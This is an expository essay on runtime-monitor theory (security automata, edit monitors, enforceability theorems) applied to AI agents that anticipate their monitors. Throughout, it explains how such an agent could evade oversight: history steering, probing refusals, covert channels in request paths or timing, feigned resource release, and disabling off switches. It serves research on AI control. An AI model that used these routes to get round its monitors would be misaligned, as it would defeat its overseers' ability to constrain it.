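# Limits of runtime enforcement against a strategic agent that anticipates the enforcer

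## What a runtime monitor does, and what it means to anticipate one

A runtime monitor watches a program while it runs and intervenes when the program is about to break a rule. Operating systems have used monitors for decades, including firewalls and the code that checks whether a user may open a file. A monitor receives the program's actions one at a time, compares what has happened so far with the rule, and either allows the next action or intervenes. This requires no understanding of the program. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) contrasts a monitor with a guard, which examines a program before it runs.

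Runtime monitors now also watch AI agents, language-model systems that run shell commands, send email and move money. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a monitor for such agents and assumes an adversary who knows the full policy but cannot alter the monitor. Most older work on monitors did not need to consider what the monitored program was trying to do. An agent that has a goal and knows the policy can plan around it, so a monitor that works exactly as designed may still fail to prevent the outcome its owner feared.

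### Traces, policies and properties

The theory describes a program only by its sequences of actions. An action is one step that the monitor can see, such as opening a file or sending a message. A trace is a sequence of actions that the program has carried out or could carry out, and a prefix is an initial part of a trace. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, consider only finite traces, because even a web server stops eventually. They call a system uniform if the program may produce any finite sequence of actions. It is nonuniform if something else, such as a type checker, has already ruled out some sequences.

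*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) defines a policy as a yes-or-no verdict on the whole set of traces a program could produce. A property is a policy that an observer can judge one trace at a time. Formally, a policy P is a property if there is a test P̂ on single traces such that P(Σ) holds exactly when P̂(σ) holds for every trace σ in the set Σ.

Some familiar policies are not properties, such as the rule that a program's output must reveal nothing about a secret number. If the program prints 7, whether it has leaked anything depends on what it would have printed had the secret been different. A monitor can't tell, because it observes only one trace and the answer depends on others.

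*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines the two kinds of property that matter most, and later work adapts its definitions. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. Access control is the standard example. If a program must never open the payroll file, opening it breaks the rule, and nothing the program does afterwards can "un-access" the file, as Ligatti and his co-authors put it. For finite traces, this means that if P̂ fails for a prefix σ, it fails for every trace that begins with σ.

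A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix of an execution can be extended to satisfy it. For example, a rule might require a program that locks a database to eventually unlock it. A program that has held the lock for a million steps could still comply on the next step, so an observer can never identify an irreparable breach. If the rule instead requires release within ten steps, it is no longer purely a liveness property, because a program still holding the lock can comply after eight steps but not after eleven.

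### No Send after FileRead

Schneider illustrates his monitors with a policy for code from an outside source, such as a Java program downloaded from the web. The policy forbids the program to send any message after it has read a file, so that it can't leak what it reads.

A two-state automaton is enough to enforce this. It starts in the state "no file read", where a FileRead moves it to the state "file read" and every other action, including Send, leaves the state unchanged. In the state "file read", Send has no transition, and every other action leaves the state unchanged. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the automaton has a transition for the program's next action. If it does, the program takes the step and the automaton follows the transition. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the program.

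In the trace *Send, FileRead, Compute, FileRead*, the monitor allows the Send because the automaton is still in the "no file read" state. The first FileRead switches the state. The new state permits every action except Send, so the monitor also allows Compute and the second FileRead, and the program finishes. In the trace *FileRead, Compute, Send*, the first action switches the state and the second leaves it unchanged. The automaton has no transition for Send from this state, so the monitor halts the program before the message leaves. The program has carried out only *FileRead, Compute*, which satisfies the policy.

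The policy approximates its author's actual goal, which is to keep the contents of files private. It is too strict in that a program that has read a harmless file can no longer send even a greeting. It also depends on the definition of Send including every way to send a message, and Schneider warns that there may be many, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

Sistla and colleagues give a present-day version of the example. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then repeats the upload command. Their monitor labels each file and passes the label along whenever the agent copies data, so it allows the first upload and blocks the second, although the two commands are identical. Because the monitor keeps a label for each file, rather than Schneider's single bit for the whole program, the agent can still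 upload files unrelated to the inventory. To find out what a command does, the monitor first runs it in a disposable copy of the file system and records its system calls. This addresses the worry about hidden ways of sending, at least for effects that pass through the calls it traces.

### Four kinds of monitor

Schneider's monitor, called a truncation monitor or security automaton, can only halt the program. Ligatti and colleagues treat a monitor more generally, as a device that takes in the actions a program attempts and outputs the actions that actually happen. A suppression monitor can halt the program, or drop individual actions and let it continue. An insertion monitor can halt the program and add actions of its own. An edit monitor can halt the program, drop actions and add them.

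Their example is a resource that programs acquire, use and release. The administrators have announced that a program may use it at most twice, but then discover that the system cannot handle the load and want to lower the limit to one use. A program written under the old rule proposes *acquire, use, use, release*. Each monitor can allow the first two actions, but they respond differently to the second *use*.

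| Monitor | Response at the second *use* | Trace that results |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Halts the program | *acquire, use* |
| Suppression | Drops the action; the program goes on to release the resource | *acquire, use, release* |
| Insertion | Adds a *release* of its own, then halts the program | *acquire, use, release* |
| Edit | Adds a *release*, drops the second *use*, and later drops the program's own *release* | *acquire, use, release*, with the program still running |

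The truncation monitor enforces the limit on use but leaves the resource locked. It could have avoided this by halting the program before *acquire*, but then it would also have halted every program that was going to comply. The theorems in the next two sections establish how far these differences in power affect what each monitor can enforce. The powers have limits even in theory. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002) point out in *More Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor cannot insert a signed document without the signing key.

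Gates have become common for AI agents. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines a gate as a monitor that allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action before the action takes irreversible effect. A gate has to decide on a payment when the agent proposes it, whereas an edit monitor can hold the payment until the matching confirmation arrives and then emit both.

### Soundness and transparency

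For Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor must be both sound and transparent to count as enforcing a policy. It is sound if every trace it lets through satisfies the policy, and transparent if it leaves unchanged any behaviour that already satisfies the policy.

"Unchanged" can be read more or less strictly. On the strict reading, the monitor must pass each action of a compliant program before it processes the next. On a looser reading, the output need only be equivalent to the input, so a monitor may, for example, remove the second of two commands that close the same file. Ray's gates must meet a strict version, under which they may never block or alter an action of a compliant trace.

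Soundness alone does not make a monitor useful. A monitor that halts every program at its first action always produces the empty trace, which by convention satisfies every property because a program that has not started has broken no rule. Bauer and colleagues observe that such a monitor therefore enforces any property, in the weak sense that requires only soundness. It even enforces the rule about eventually releasing a resource, because no program ever acquires one. Transparency alone is not enough either, since a monitor that never intervenes is perfectly transparent but prevents no violations.

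The degenerate case, in which the monitor blocks everything, occurs in practice. Ray used 23 language models to judge whether requests were violations, and set each model's blocking threshold with a statistical procedure that limits the rate of missed violations. With the limit at 5%, all 23 thresholds blocked every request. The guarantee on missed violations was valid, but the resulting assistant would have been useless.

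Soundness restricts the monitor's output, and transparency restricts what the monitor may do to compliant input, but neither determines how it should change input that breaks the rule. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) credits Bielova and co-authors with noticing this gap. Three of the four monitors in the table reach the same trace by different interventions, and the two conditions give no reason to prefer one of them over another. This hardly matters for a program without aims, but an agent that can decide to present rule-breaking input can also trigger the monitor's response at will.

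### The strategic agent

A strategic agent is a monitored party that has a goal, knows or learns the monitor's rule, and chooses its actions accordingly. It need not be malicious or capable of deliberation, so the term covers both an attacker who has read the policy and a program that has merely learned by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this kind of trial-and-error learning, called reinforcement learning, when a supervisor may override the program's actions. It describes two ways in which a program might learn to avoid the overrides. The program can change its surroundings so that the supervisor interferes less, for instance by disabling an off switch in advance, or it can pick an action at the present step that does not trigger the constraint. Whether it develops either habit depends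 on its training algorithm.

An agent's knowledge of the rule does not by itself make a monitor less sound. A monitor that is sound on a uniform system is sound for every sequence of actions, including those a clever adversary would select. But an agent with a goal looks through the traces the monitor allows for the one that best serves that goal. The agent might do three things, and the following sections test each against the evidence.

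The agent might try to produce a trace that violates the policy. This cannot succeed if the monitor is sound, so the agent has to attack the conditions that soundness depends on. According to Schneider, these include that the monitor must receive every relevant action, that it must be able to stop the program, and that the program must be unable to tamper with it. Under the policy "no Send after FileRead", the agent would look for a channel that the definition of Send leaves out, or try to reset the automaton's state to "no file read". Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks on the operating system's kernel and escapes from the sandbox, as is usual in the field.

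The agent might instead use history steering, which means reaching the unwanted outcome through steps that the policy permits. Suppose another program uploads everything in a shared folder each night. The agent reads the confidential file, copies it into the folder and stops. It never executes a Send, and the automaton accepts every step, but the nightly upload still takes the file outside. The agent can also steer the history to gain a permission. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that denies a protected call unless an approval is on record. An agent that wants to make the call can try to get an approval recorded, perhaps by describing the request as something harmless.

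A monitor can allow an unsafe action because the policy itself permits it, and Palumbo and colleagues exclude such actions from their guarantee. Sometimes a better policy fixes the problem. For example, labels that follow the data stop an agent from copying a secret into an innocent-looking file and uploading that file. But this remedy works only where a better policy exists and a monitor can enforce it without stopping legitimate work.

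Finally, the agent might use the monitor's reactions, either as information or as a tool. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) shows that when a database refuses any query whose answer would compromise privacy, the refusals themselves can leak information. The same could happen with labelled files. An agent that does not know which files are confidential can copy each one to a scratch file and try to upload the copy, and every refusal identifies a file worth pursuing by other means.

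An agent that anticipates a monitor can also use it as a tool. The truncation monitor in the table leaves the resource locked when it halts the agent, so an agent that wants to keep the resource from its rivals only has to acquire it and then break the rule on purpose. An insertion monitor could be even more useful to the agent if it adds an action that the agent had no authority to perform.

An agent that survives a block will propose something else, so the monitor's interventions change what the monitor has to judge next, even when nobody exploits this deliberately. Statistics that a gate like Ray's collects on unblocked behaviour may not carry over to this closed loop. When Ray reran the same tasks with and without a gate, some attacks succeeded only with the gate in place. Ray reads those cases as proof that blocking alters later behaviour. They are not evidence of strategy, since an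 agent can change course after a refusal without having planned to provoke one.

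## Theorems on monitors that can only halt the program

A truncation monitor can do less than the other kinds, and the classification of monitors began with it. In 2000 Schneider derived its limits from the only information it has when it decides whether to halt the program, which is the trace so far and the action the program is about to take. It cannot reason about runs that have not happened, as compilers and theorem provers can because they work from the program's text.

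### Three conditions and a theorem

A monitor decides whether to halt a program by applying a test P̂ to the current trace alone, so it can enforce a policy P only if P is a property.

A further condition follows because a program can stop at any time. Suppose a trace fails the test after five actions but would pass after a sixth. If the monitor allows the fifth action and the program then crashes, the remaining trace is a violation. The monitor therefore has to reject the trace at the fifth action, which also rules out every longer trace that starts with the same five actions, including the one that would pass. So if P̂(τ) fails for a finite trace τ, P̂(τσ) must fail for every continuation σ. Schneider calls such a policy prefix-closed. The rule that a program must release any resource it acquires is not prefix-closed, because *acquire* breaks the rule and *acquire, release* satisfies it.

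The last condition requires every infinite trace that fails the test to have a finite prefix that also fails, because a monitor that halts a program does so after a finite number of steps.

Any trace that violates the policy has a finite prefix that fails the test, and by prefix closure no continuation of that prefix passes. This is the definition of a safety property, so a truncation monitor can enforce only safety properties. Schneider did not claim the converse, and he gave a time limit as an example of a safety property that no monitor can enforce. That example later helped lead to a better theorem.

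Two truncation monitors watching the same program together enforce both of their safety policies, so an owner can write a complicated policy as a list of simple ones. A monitor for a strict policy also enforces any laxer policy that the strict one implies, though it will halt some programs that have not violated the laxer one.

### Secrets, waiting and payment

The rule that a program's output must reveal nothing about a secret is not a property, as Schneider shows. A property is a test applied to each trace on its own, so a program that satisfies one still satisfies it after some of its traces are removed. Removing traces can break the rule about secrets. Suppose a program may print any digit, whatever the secret digit is, so its output reveals nothing. If we keep only the traces in which the printed digit equals the secret, the resulting program prints the secret. No test on single traces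 can accept the first program and reject the second. A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter safety property, such as "no Send after FileRead".

Availability is unenforceable for a different reason. The rule that no program may wait forever for a shared printer is a liveness property, like the rule about unlocking the database. If the rule instead limits the wait to 100 steps, every violation shows at the 101st, so it becomes a safety property, and a truncation monitor can enforce it by halting the system before that step. The waiting program gains little, since the rule holds only because the system has stopped, and the program still has no printer.

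Schneider's automaton for online sales has a similar gap. It forbids a seller who has received payment from doing anything except deliver, but a seller who takes the money and then stops altogether does not violate it. The stronger rule that payment guarantees delivery is not a safety property. A truncation monitor can only prevent actions, so it cannot constrain an agent that gets what it wants by doing nothing.

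### How much the monitor has to compute

The three conditions do not limit how hard the test P̂ may be to compute. Viswanathan pointed out, also in 2000, that a real monitor needs a test that some algorithm can complete in finite time on every finite trace. In 2006 Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider proved his main result again in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, using their own model, in which the first event of every trace encodes the program's text so that the monitor can look a few steps ahead. Without a limit on computation, the monitor could read the program at the first step, work out whether it will ever finish, and so enforce the rule that every program must eventually halt, which is a liveness property. Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will halt.

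With the limit added, the policies that meet the conditions are exactly the co-recursively enumerable ones. For each of these policies, there is a procedure that takes a program as input, stops and rejects it if it can violate the policy, and runs forever if it cannot. Given a computable test, the procedure lists the finite prefixes of all the program's traces, tests each in turn, and rejects the program when one fails. Conversely, given such a procedure, we can build a test that runs it on the program for as many steps as the trace is long and fails the trace if the procedure has stopped by then. This test is computable and meets all the conditions.

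The result means that monitors can enforce some policies that static analysis cannot, since static analysis has to accept or reject a program before it runs. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must never write to the first 512 cells of its storage, which represent a disk's boot sector. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever write there, because that would solve the halting problem. A monitor can still enforce the rule by letting the program run and intervening just before the first such write, if one ever comes.

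### Why the original class was too large

The test in the second half of that proof rejects a trace at whatever point the procedure finishes, which may be long after the program has done its damage. None of the conditions requires the rejection to come early enough for the monitor to prevent that damage.

Hamlen and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a trusted service that lends a resource to untrusted programs. Once the service has lent the resource, it cannot take it back or halt the program to stop further use. A program can declare *release*, after which the service may lend the resource to another program. The owner wants no program to *use* the resource after declaring *release*.

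Two tests can check whether a program uses the resource after releasing it. A forward-looking test rejects a trace that contains *release* if the program could still use the resource in some continuation, while a backward-looking test rejects a trace only once a *use* has followed a *release*. Both accept the same programs, since a program that could use the resource after releasing it has some trace in which it does. The backward-looking test is easy to compute, so the policy belongs to the original class. But only the forward-looking test would solve the owner's problem, and it is undecidable.

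A monitor with the backward-looking test allows the *release* in the trace *use, release, use*, and the service lends the resource to a second program. Then the first program uses it again. The monitor detects the violation only then, when two programs have access and the service cannot revoke it from either. An ordinary program might do this because of a bug, but a strategic agent that wants to keep its access while appearing to give it up would do it on purpose, knowing that detection comes too late.

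The monitor's own response can also break the policy. A rule that no program may ever terminate is easy to test, but a truncation monitor can respond to a violation only by terminating the program, which also breaks the rule. Similarly, if a program must perform some action, such as writing a log entry, before it terminates, the monitor breaks that rule by terminating the program before the action occurs. Both rules meet all the conditions, but no truncation monitor can enforce either.

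The original class is therefore only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce. To correct it, Hamlen and colleagues judge the monitor and the program together. They consider a rewriter, an algorithm R that turns each program M into a modified program R(M). R(M) must always satisfy the policy and must be equivalent to M whenever M already satisfied it. Inserting a monitor's checks into a program's code is one way to rewrite it. They propose that monitors can enforce exactly the co-recursively enumerable policies that some rewriter can also enforce. Under modest assumptions about what counts as equivalent, they prove that for any such policy, and whichever test the owner has in mind, a monitor can reject every bad prefix without ever rejecting a program that complies.

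Rewriting alone can enforce some policies that monitoring cannot. Suppose a program must behave exactly as it would if a secret file did not exist. A monitor would have to compare the program's runs with and without the file, which need not match step by step, and the comparison might never finish. A rewriter can alter the program so that its directory listings omit the file, without deciding whether the program would have reacted to it.

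### Monitors that keep less of the past

Schneider's automata may have infinitely many states, and some safety properties need them. For example, if a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values, the monitor has to store a number that can grow without limit. Schneider expected real policies to need only modest memory. Fong (2004) asked in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* what a monitor can still enforce when it keeps only part of the history. His main case is a monitor that stores the set of actions that have occurred, but not their order or how often each occurred.

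A monitor that stores only the set of past actions is strictly weaker than one that stores the full history. Suppose a policy permits the sequence *a, b, c, d*, the sequence *b, a, d, c*, and the prefixes of both. After *a, b* the only permitted action is *c*, and after *b, a* it is *d*. A monitor with the full history can distinguish these cases, but one that stores only the set has {*a, b*} in both. To let both compliant sequences through, it must permit both *c* and *d* from that state, so it also lets through *a, b, d, c*, which violates the policy. An agent that knows what the monitor stores can find such a sequence by the same reasoning. The owner can prevent this by having the monitor refuse both actions, but then it blocks compliant programs.

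Many practical policies can be enforced without knowing the order of past actions. The Chinese Wall policy, which commercial consultancies use to avoid conflicts of interest, forbids a consultant who has seen one company's files to open a competitor's. To enforce it, a monitor only needs to record which files the consultant has opened. Another of Fong's examples sorts programs into classes by what they do. A browser may open network connections, and an editor may read the user's files, but no class of program may do both. The monitor permits an action if at least one class allows it along with everything the program has already done. Once a program has connected to the network, it can no longer read the user's files, and vice versa.

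Fong arranges monitors in a hierarchy according to the information they keep. A monitor with no memory is at the bottom and can only ban a fixed list of actions. A monitor that keeps the full history is at the top. Some monitors in between are not comparable. Java's stack inspection bases its decisions on the functions that are currently running, so it can forbid *b* while *a* is running. A monitor that stores only the set of past calls cannot do this, because the set does not show which calls are still open. But stack inspection cannot forbid *b* once *a* has returned, because *a* is no longer on the stack. An agent can therefore call *a*, wait for it to finish, and then call *b*.

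These comparisons depend on what counts as an action. If every action includes its position in the sequence, a monitor that stores only the set of past actions can recover their order and enforce everything that a monitor with the full history can. The designer therefore has to choose both how actions are described and what the monitor remembers, and less detail in one may require more in the other.

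### Actions that no monitor can stop

No truncation monitor can enforce a time limit in seconds. "No program may wait more than 100 seconds" is a safety property for the same reason as the limit of 100 steps. But halting the system stops only its steps, and the 101st second still passes.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) extended the theory to distinguish actions that a monitor can control, by halting the system before they happen, from actions that it can only observe. A monitor can only observe clock ticks, and most monitors can only observe an administrator's decision to give a user a role or a permission.

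They compare two policies in a system where each *tick* marks one unit of time and the monitor can observe, but not prevent, a *tick* or a *fail*. The first policy forbids any *login* for three time units after a *fail*. A monitor can enforce this by counting ticks and halting the system if a *login* comes too early. The second policy requires a *deliver* within three time units of every *request*. The trace *request, tick, tick, tick* still complies, so a transparent monitor has to accept it. One more *tick*, which the monitor cannot prevent, violates the policy. The monitor also cannot block the *request* at the outset, because the delivery might have come in time.

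Basin and colleagues generalise the notion of safety to match. Let U be the set of traces that can occur at all, and let O be the set of actions that are only observable. Their version adds the requirement that the irreparable prefix does not end in an action from O. Formally, a policy P is (U, O)-safety if every trace σ that is in U but not in P has a finite prefix σ′ such that

- σ′ does not end in an action from O, and
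- no continuation of σ′ is in both P and U.

The login policy qualifies because each violation happens at a *login*, which the monitor can control. The delivery policy does not qualify, because its violations happen at a *tick*, which the monitor cannot control.

Their main theorem is that, provided an algorithm can recognise the finite traces in U, a monitor can enforce P if and only if P is (U, O)-safety, the empty trace complies, and an algorithm can decide which finite traces are prefixes of compliant traces in U. Schneider started from the case where O is empty and U contains every trace.

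The new condition also accounts for the resource example. The service cannot stop a program from using a borrowed resource, so *use* belongs to O, and every irreparable prefix of the trace *release, use* ends in *use*. The backward-looking test therefore no longer counts as enforcing the policy.

Whether a monitor can enforce a policy can depend on whether it controls a single action. One policy in the paper requires a system that meets a *fail* to undo its earlier actions in reverse order before it does anything else. A monitor can enforce this policy if it can control *fail*, but not if it can only observe it, because a second *fail* may then arrive when the system has undone only half of its actions.

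An owner can sometimes use an algorithm to check whether a policy is enforceable before relying on it. Basin and colleagues show that when finite automata describe both the policy and U, this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For temporal logic with explicit time limits, it is EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder still. The undo policy needs an automaton with a stack, and no algorithm can decide enforceability for every policy of that kind.

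The choice of U needs care when the monitored party is strategic, because the theorem guarantees nothing about traces outside U. An owner can safely exclude traces in which time stops. But an owner who excludes a trace merely because no program has ever produced it is predicting how programs will behave, and an agent that learns of the prediction can deliberately produce that trace.

### Soundness against an agent that knows the rule

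None of these theorems refers to the monitored program's goals. This helps soundness, because a proof that covers every sequence of actions needs no model of the agent that chooses one. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives a current version of the argument for AI agents that test computer systems for weaknesses. Such an agent should be able to attack only the client's systems.

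The operator writes a contract that lists the permitted targets, the kinds of effect the agent may and may not cause, a budget for each resource, and where the agent may send each kind of data. In the main example, the agent may send up to 10,000 web requests in total to subdomains of example.com, using only GET and HEAD requests, which ordinarily only retrieve information. It may not touch local files or start processes, and it may report only to the operator's dashboard. The monitor allows or denies each proposed effect after checking it against the contract and the effects it has already allowed.

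The agent requests a permitted page, and the server redirects it to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor allowed the original request but denies the next one because the new address is outside the contract. Another page contains a hidden instruction to send all findings to an outside site, and the agent obeys. The monitor does not have to detect that someone has tricked the agent. It denies this request too because the destination is outside the contract.

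The theorem is that for every finite sequence of proposed effects, the effects that the monitor allows satisfy the contract. The proof is by induction on the trace, the sequence of effects allowed so far. The trace starts empty and satisfies the contract. Suppose the current trace satisfies it and the agent proposes another effect. If the monitor denies the effect, the trace doesn't change. If the monitor allows it, the effect has passed the check against the current trace, so the longer trace also satisfies the contract. David and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. No step depends on the agent, so the theorem holds even if the agent has a backdoor, is following an attacker's instructions, or is only pretending to be aligned.

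The theorem also covers an agent that changes its plans after each denial, because by the end of any finite run the agent has made a definite sequence of proposals, and the theorem holds for that sequence. The theorem does not extend to infinite traces. The monitor in the paper denies single effects and lets the agent continue, so strictly speaking it is a suppression monitor, but the same induction works for a monitor that halts at the first denial.

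The guarantee holds in a real system only if every effect that the contract governs passes through the monitor before it happens, a requirement called complete mediation in computer security. The system has to describe each effect correctly, deliver the description to the monitor in time, and have no way to carry out the effect after the monitor denies it. This can be difficult even for ordinary web requests. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can observe that the agent is connecting to an address, but encryption hides whether the request is a GET or a POST, which typically submits data. To enforce the example contract, the monitor has to sit where it can read the request before encryption, for instance in the agent's browsing tool. The phrase "subdomains of example.com" also has to be translated into a list of IP addresses, which goes out of date when someone points a name at a different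 machine.

Optimizations can undermine complete mediation. Schneider describes one in which the hardware forwards only the memory accesses that would change the monitor's state. A program that corrupts this filter defeats the monitor without having to modify the monitor itself.

New tools can break complete mediation too. If the agent acquires a kernel module or a tool with direct hardware access, it can cause effects that bypass the monitor, and the theorem no longer applies. David and colleagues show that no procedure can perfectly vet tools in advance when the tools can carry out arbitrary computations. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem, because someone could write a tool that simulates another program and causes a forbidden effect only if that program halts. A cautious procedure that also rejects some harmless tools is still possible. The paper's remedy is to run new tools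 in a sandbox that routes all their effects through the monitor, so the monitor does not have to predict what a tool will do.

Even an effect that passes through the monitor can carry information that the monitor does not observe. In the example contract, the description of a web request includes its destination, port, method and size, but not the path of the page. An agent could put a stolen password in the path of a GET request to a permitted server, and the monitor would allow the request unless another component had labelled it as a disclosure. The paper's threat model includes an attacker who controls the server under test, and that attacker could read the password. The agent could also encode information in the delays between requests.

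David and colleagues also state that a monitor limited to allowing or blocking can enforce a policy exactly when compliance depends only on what the monitor observes and every violation has a finite bad prefix. They acknowledge that they assume both directions of this equivalence, so it is more a list of what someone would have to prove about a particular monitor than a theorem of the kind Basin and colleagues proved.

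Under the contract's definition, denied effects do not enter the trace, and the budget counts only effects in the trace. An agent can therefore study its monitor by proposing forbidden effects without using up its budget. The agent in the example could propose a million forbidden requests and still have all 10,000 permitted ones left, whereas a truncation monitor would end the run at the first forbidden one.

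## Theorems on monitors that suppress, insert or edit actions

A truncation monitor can prevent a violation only by ending the program. A monitor that can also drop actions or add its own has more ways to keep a trace within the policy. Whether this lets it enforce more policies depends on which traces the program can produce and how long the monitor may hold an action back, both of which a strategic agent can influence.

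### How each monitor handles an action

Bauer and colleagues model every monitor as a machine that reads the actions a program attempts and emits the actions that happen. At each step the machine is in some state q, which stores any information it has kept about the past, and it reads the next attempted action a.

- A truncation monitor has only a transition function δ, like the automaton for "no Send after FileRead". Where δ gives no next state, the monitor halts the program.
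- A suppression monitor also has a function ω that marks each transition with + or −. On +, the monitor emits a. On −, it discards a, emits nothing and lets the program continue.
- An insertion monitor has δ and a function γ. If γ(a, q) = (τ, q′), the monitor emits the sequence τ and moves to state q′. It has not yet dealt with a, so it looks at a again from the new state.
- An edit monitor has δ, ω and γ.

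The functions δ and γ never both apply to the same action and state, so the monitor's behaviour is deterministic. An agent that has read the rules and remembers what it has attempted can compute the monitor's next response, including any actions the monitor will insert.

Bauer and colleagues say that a monitor *precisely* enforces a property P̂ if, for every trace σ that the program can produce,

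1. whenever P̂(σ) holds, the monitor emits each action of σ before it reads the next, and
2. the complete output satisfies P̂.

This combines soundness with the strict reading of transparency. A monitor that is only sound enforces the property *conservatively*, and may alter the actions of programs that would have complied anyway.

### Why a uniform system removes the extra power

Three of the paper's six theorems have the same conclusion. If an insertion, suppression or edit monitor precisely enforces a property on a uniform system, the property is a safety property. Suppose it were not. Then some trace τ violates the policy, but a longer trace that begins with τ and continues with σ satisfies it. When the monitor reads the last action of τ, it has two options:

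- If it emits the action, the program can stop there, and the output violates the policy.
- If it does anything else, the program can go on with σ, and the monitor has altered a compliant trace.

A uniform system contains both the trace that stops and the trace that continues, so the monitor fails whether it lets the action through or does something else. Dropping or inserting actions doesn't help, because either counts as doing something else. Truncation monitors can already enforce every safety property that an algorithm can test and that accepts the empty trace, so on a uniform system the power to drop and insert actions doesn't let a monitor precisely enforce any more properties.

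An agent that can emit any finite sequence of actions makes the system uniform. If it also has a goal, it can look for a τ that serves the goal and stop after emitting it. For example, if a program must release whatever it acquires, τ is *acquire* and σ is *release*, and an agent that wants to keep the resource never releases it.

### Traces that the program cannot produce

A monitor avoids the dilemma if something prevents the program from stopping at τ. Bauer and colleagues imagine a system in which every trace ends with an action, *stop*, that occurs nowhere else. An insertion monitor in this system can emit all of τ and wait, since another action must follow. If the next action is *stop*, the monitor inserts σ and halts the program. If the program continues with σ itself, the monitor does not intervene.

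An insertion monitor can enforce many rules such as "release the resource within ten steps". It inserts the release when the program reaches the limit or stops, whichever comes first. To let the monitor detect that a program has stopped, the owner can modify programs to issue *stop* before they exit, and count a timeout as *stop* for a program that loops without doing anything the monitor can see.

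The exact condition makes the role of the missing traces plain. Let Σ be the set of traces that the program can produce. An insertion monitor can precisely enforce P̂ if and only if there is a function γₚ that supplies repairs, such that for every finite sequence σ that fails P̂, either

- no trace in Σ that extends σ satisfies P̂, or
- σ is not in Σ, and σ followed by γₚ(σ) satisfies P̂.

Where the first alternative holds, the monitor can safely halt the program. Where the second holds, it can tolerate a temporary violation because the program cannot end at that point. In a uniform system every finite sequence is in Σ, so the second alternative never applies, and the first is the definition of a safety property.

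The condition for suppression monitors is similar, except that the monitor cannot insert repairs. For every trace in Σ that extends the failing sequence, what remains after the monitor's deletions must comply. A suppression monitor therefore relies on the program to complete the trace.

The example of the overloaded resource illustrates this dependence. Its programs can produce only three traces: *acquire, release*; *acquire, use, release*; and *acquire, use, use, release*. The tightened policy accepts the first two. A trace that ended after *acquire* would leave the resource locked, but the suppression monitor can emit *acquire* because every trace in the system goes on to *release*. It then emits the first *use*, drops any second *use*, and emits *release*.

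If the program is replaced with an agent that can stop at any time, the agent can acquire the resource and then do nothing more. The monitor has no *release* to pass on and cannot add one. It also could not have dropped *acquire* at the start, because that would have altered the compliant trace *acquire, release*. An insertion monitor could still free the resource if it received a signal that the agent had stopped.

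The mechanism that excludes the missing traces therefore matters when the agent is strategic. An operating system timeout works whether or not the agent cooperates, but a *stop* event that depends on code inside the program is weaker, because an agent that can rewrite that code can delete the event.

The last of the six theorems is that edit monitors can precisely enforce the same properties as insertion monitors, even in a nonuniform system. An insertion monitor can match a suppression monitor, though more crudely. Where the suppression monitor would drop an action, some other continuation of the trace would comply, so the insertion monitor emits that continuation and halts the program. A suppression monitor cannot always match an insertion monitor, because it cannot supply a missing *release*.

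Suppression still has practical advantages. The compliant continuation may be hard or impossible to compute, and halting the program is a drastic response to one excess *use*. Bauer and colleagues measure the difference between what the program attempted and what happened by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Dropping an action adds one to this distance, whereas an inserted ending may differ from the attempted one by any amount.

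### Buying apples

Edit monitors become more useful when the owner accepts conservative enforcement. The paper's example is a market in which *take(n)* means taking n apples and *pay(n)* means paying for n apples. The policy requires customers to pay for the apples they take, either before or after taking them.

When a customer attempts *take(2)*, the monitor withholds it. If the next action is *pay(2)*, the monitor emits *take(2), pay(2)* together. Otherwise, it emits a warning and abandons the purchase. When a customer pays first, the monitor withholds the payment and lets other actions through until the matching *take* arrives. The sequence *pay(2), browse, take(2)* therefore becomes *browse, take(2), pay(2)*. The enforcement is only conservative because the monitor reorders the actions even though the customer complied.

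A customer who stops after *take(2)*, hoping for free apples, gets nothing because the apples have not moved. The agent that acquired a resource and then stopped succeeded, however, because the suppression monitor had to pass *acquire* on immediately.

### Withholding actions until the trace is valid

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker defined *effective* enforcement, which permits this kind of delay. It keeps soundness but relaxes transparency. On compliant input, the monitor's final output must equal the input, or be equivalent to it under some agreed relation, but the monitor need not emit each action before it reads the next.

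An edit monitor avoids this dilemma by withholding the last action of τ. If the program stops there, the output is an earlier, compliant prefix. If the program continues with σ, the monitor emits everything it has withheld, and the output equals the input. On finite traces in a uniform system, an edit monitor can therefore enforce every property that an algorithm can test and that accepts the empty trace.

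Infinite traces need more care, because a monitor might go on withholding forever. Ligatti and colleagues define a *renewal property* as one for which an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes comply. Formally, for every infinite trace σ,

P̂(σ) ⇔ every prefix σ′ of σ is itself a prefix of some finite τ that begins σ and satisfies P̂.

They prove that an edit monitor can effectively enforce any renewal property that accepts the empty trace and is decidable on finite traces. The monitor queues actions and releases them whenever the trace so far complies. If an infinite trace complies, it has infinitely many compliant prefixes, so the monitor eventually releases every action. If it does not comply, it has a last compliant prefix, and the monitor releases nothing after it.

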